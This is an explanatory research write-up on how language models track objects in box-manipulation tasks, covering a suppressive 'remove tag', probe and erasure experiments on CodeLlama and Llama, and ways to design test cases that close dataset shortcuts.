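After the coat is removed from Box 2, no box ever contains a coat again. Leaving "coat" out of every later answer is therefore correct, so even perfect accuracy could not show whether a model had used the box number.

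Moves are a partial exception. The erasure test suggests that "Move the coffee in Box 0 to Box 1" also puts a remove tag on "coffee", yet the correct answer for Box 1 includes the coffee. When the model answers correctly, the "present" signal at Box 1 must outweigh the tag. The tag therefore makes the model less likely to name an object but doesn't rule it out, and the dataset did contain some texts that the model would get wrong if the tag always ruled objects out.

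### Three cases that separate the two rules

Each of Tang and colleagues' new cases breaks one of the three rules. In shortened form:

| Case | Start | Operations | Question | Local removal | Global removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | pill in Box 0, hat in Box 3 | remove hat from Box 0 | Box 3 | hat | hat missing |
| Two copies | pill in Box 0, jar and another pill in Box 3 | remove pill from Box 0 | Box 3 | jar, pill | jar |
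| Put back | apple in Box 0, peach in Box 1 | remove peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | Box 0 | apple, peach | apple |

In the first case, Box 0 contains only the pill, so no hat can be removed from it and the hat in Box 3 stays there. In the second, the removal empties Box 0 and leaves the other pill where it was. In the third, the peach is in no box after the removal, and is then put in Box 0 with the apple. A tag that affects every box would suppress the hat, the second pill and the returned peach.

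The researchers wrote 300 texts for each case and measured how often the model wrongly dropped the object. They then erased the remove tag in the failed texts and measured how often the object came back:

| | CodeLlama-13B: dropped | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: dropped | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two copies | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
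| Put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The repair rates apply only to the failures, and they come from whichever single layer worked best. In CodeLlama, the repairs amount to about 55%, 41% and 15% of all texts in the three cases. So the tag can account for most of the failures in the first two cases.

In the third case, most of CodeLlama's failures remain. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to order the removal and the put correctly, which erasing the tag can't do. A simpler possibility is that CodeLlama would leave out the peach even after an ordinary put, since it rarely lists both described and added objects when nothing has been removed. Testing the same texts with an object that had never been in a box would show how much of the 62% is due to the removal.

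Erasing the tag also brings removed objects back in ordinary texts, where they should stay removed, so it isn't a general fix. To use it, you would have to know beforehand which removals the model is about to apply too widely.

### The larger model and the returned peach

Llama-3.1-70B often failed the other two cases but almost never dropped the returned peach, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few failures.

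The larger model may follow the latest sentence that mentions an object. The last sentence about the peach puts it in Box 0, so this rule gives the right answer. The last sentences about the hat and the pill describe removals, so the rule gives the wrong answer for both.

This rule still doesn't track which pill left which box. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama kept the second pill in 73% of texts. Llama probably also makes some use of the box number, which would fit the larger drop for removals from the queried box.

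Another case could test the latest-mention rule. Suppose Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text says "Remove the pill from Box 0. Put the pill into Box 5." The model is then asked what Box 3 contains. A model that follows the latest mention would place the pill in Box 5 and omit it from Box 3. If a later put cancels the remove tag, the model should still name the pill in Box 3.

### Whether the first case is fair

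"Remove the hat from Box 0" has a false premise when the hat is in Box 3. A person might assume the speaker had the wrong number and take the hat out of Box 3. A model that omits the hat may be making the same assumption, so we can't count all of the 84% and 49% as tracking errors.

The case with two copies is better evidence, because its instruction can be carried out and names the right box. Both models failed less often in this case, as you would expect if some failures in the first case came from correcting the instruction. The two cases also differ in other ways, so the difference in failure rates doesn't measure that effect.

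Making the outcome explicit would be fairer. A text could read, "Mara looked for the hat in Box 0 to remove it, but it wasn't there." The hat's location is then clear, though the text still mentions removing it. The text could instead state at the start that an instruction has no effect if the named box doesn't contain the object. Asking people the original question would also help, since they might not all answer "hat".

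### Longer series of operations

In CodeLlama, the probe's accuracy at the box number fell roughly linearly with each further sentence, while its accuracy at the object stayed fairly steady. Erasing the remove tag was about equally effective wherever the removal occurred, in texts with up to 12 operations.

Tang and colleagues say the mechanism is fragile in long texts partly because tags weaken. This doesn't fit their own results for removal very well, because the model doesn't seem to use the signal that weakens. It explains puts better, since they depend on the signal at the box number. The remove tag may instead cause problems in long texts because it lasts, since a longer text has more chances to mention another pill or bring back the first one.

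Probes at later sentences could barely recover which objects earlier sentences had removed. This means tags from several removals do not build up in one place, so the model must combine them when it reaches the question.

### Newer models and old values

No published study seems to have run the three cases on newer models. Later work on tracking mostly leaves out removal. Oh and Demberg used swaps, and Drożdż and Heilbron limited their stories to objects that move between places, so no object is removed entirely. Near-perfect scores on those stories don't show whether a model can handle global removal.

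The closest recent evidence concerns replaced values. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave models dialogues in which a user changes a preference several times, then asked for the current one. Models usually erred by giving an old preference. This is the opposite of global removal, because the models suppress the outdated information too little.

The researchers found another gap between the information a probe could decode and the information the model used. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. With shuffled labels, such probes assigned it 3.2% to 6.4%.

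Telling a model that something no longer applies can make it more likely to give the old answer. Some dialogues included a reminder that an old preference was no longer current. When the researchers moved this reminder closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old answer with the reminder in either position. The box objects' scores similarly mostly rose when a removal sentence was added to the text. A sentence that cancels a fact also mentions it, which may make the old answer more available to the model.

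Larger models still have trouble when the history is long. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, including logs of parcels moving between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's replies hit the length limit. Both got all 40 right when given the final state instead of the history. The experiment didn't test for a remove tag, but it shows that we can't assume newer models track state reliably.

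### Writing cases from a template's constraints

Kim and Schuster blocked four shortcuts when they designed the box dataset. This one got through because it depends on rules that keep the box world consistent, which are easy to overlook as a source of shortcuts. A designer can look for such shortcuts by listing everything the generator never does, then asking what a model could ignore as a result:

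| What the generator guarantees | What a model could get away with | Text that breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each object occurs once | Dropping a removed object from every box | Two boxes contain a pill, and one pill leaves |
| Removals name the right box | Ignoring the box number | The instruction names a box without the hat |
| A put introduces a new object | Never restoring a removed object | The peach comes back |
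| Every operation takes place | Reacting to the verb alone | "Nobody removed the coat from Box 2." |
| Boxes never move | Treating each box's contents separately | "Put Box 1 into Box 2." |

The first three rows are Tang and colleagues' cases. The fourth is a natural next test for the remove tag, because the coat follows a form of "remove" but stays where it is. Guo and colleagues tested related cases, using operations that take effect only if a later line confirms them. In a small exploratory test, Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect was stated where it happened.

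Each new text also needs a control that breaks the same guarantee without the operation under test. For the two pills, the control would be the same description with no removal. If the model leaves out the second pill in the control too, the cause is its trouble with duplicates, not the remove tag. The published failure rates have no such baseline, so the best evidence that the tag causes the failures is the share of them that erasing the tag repairs.
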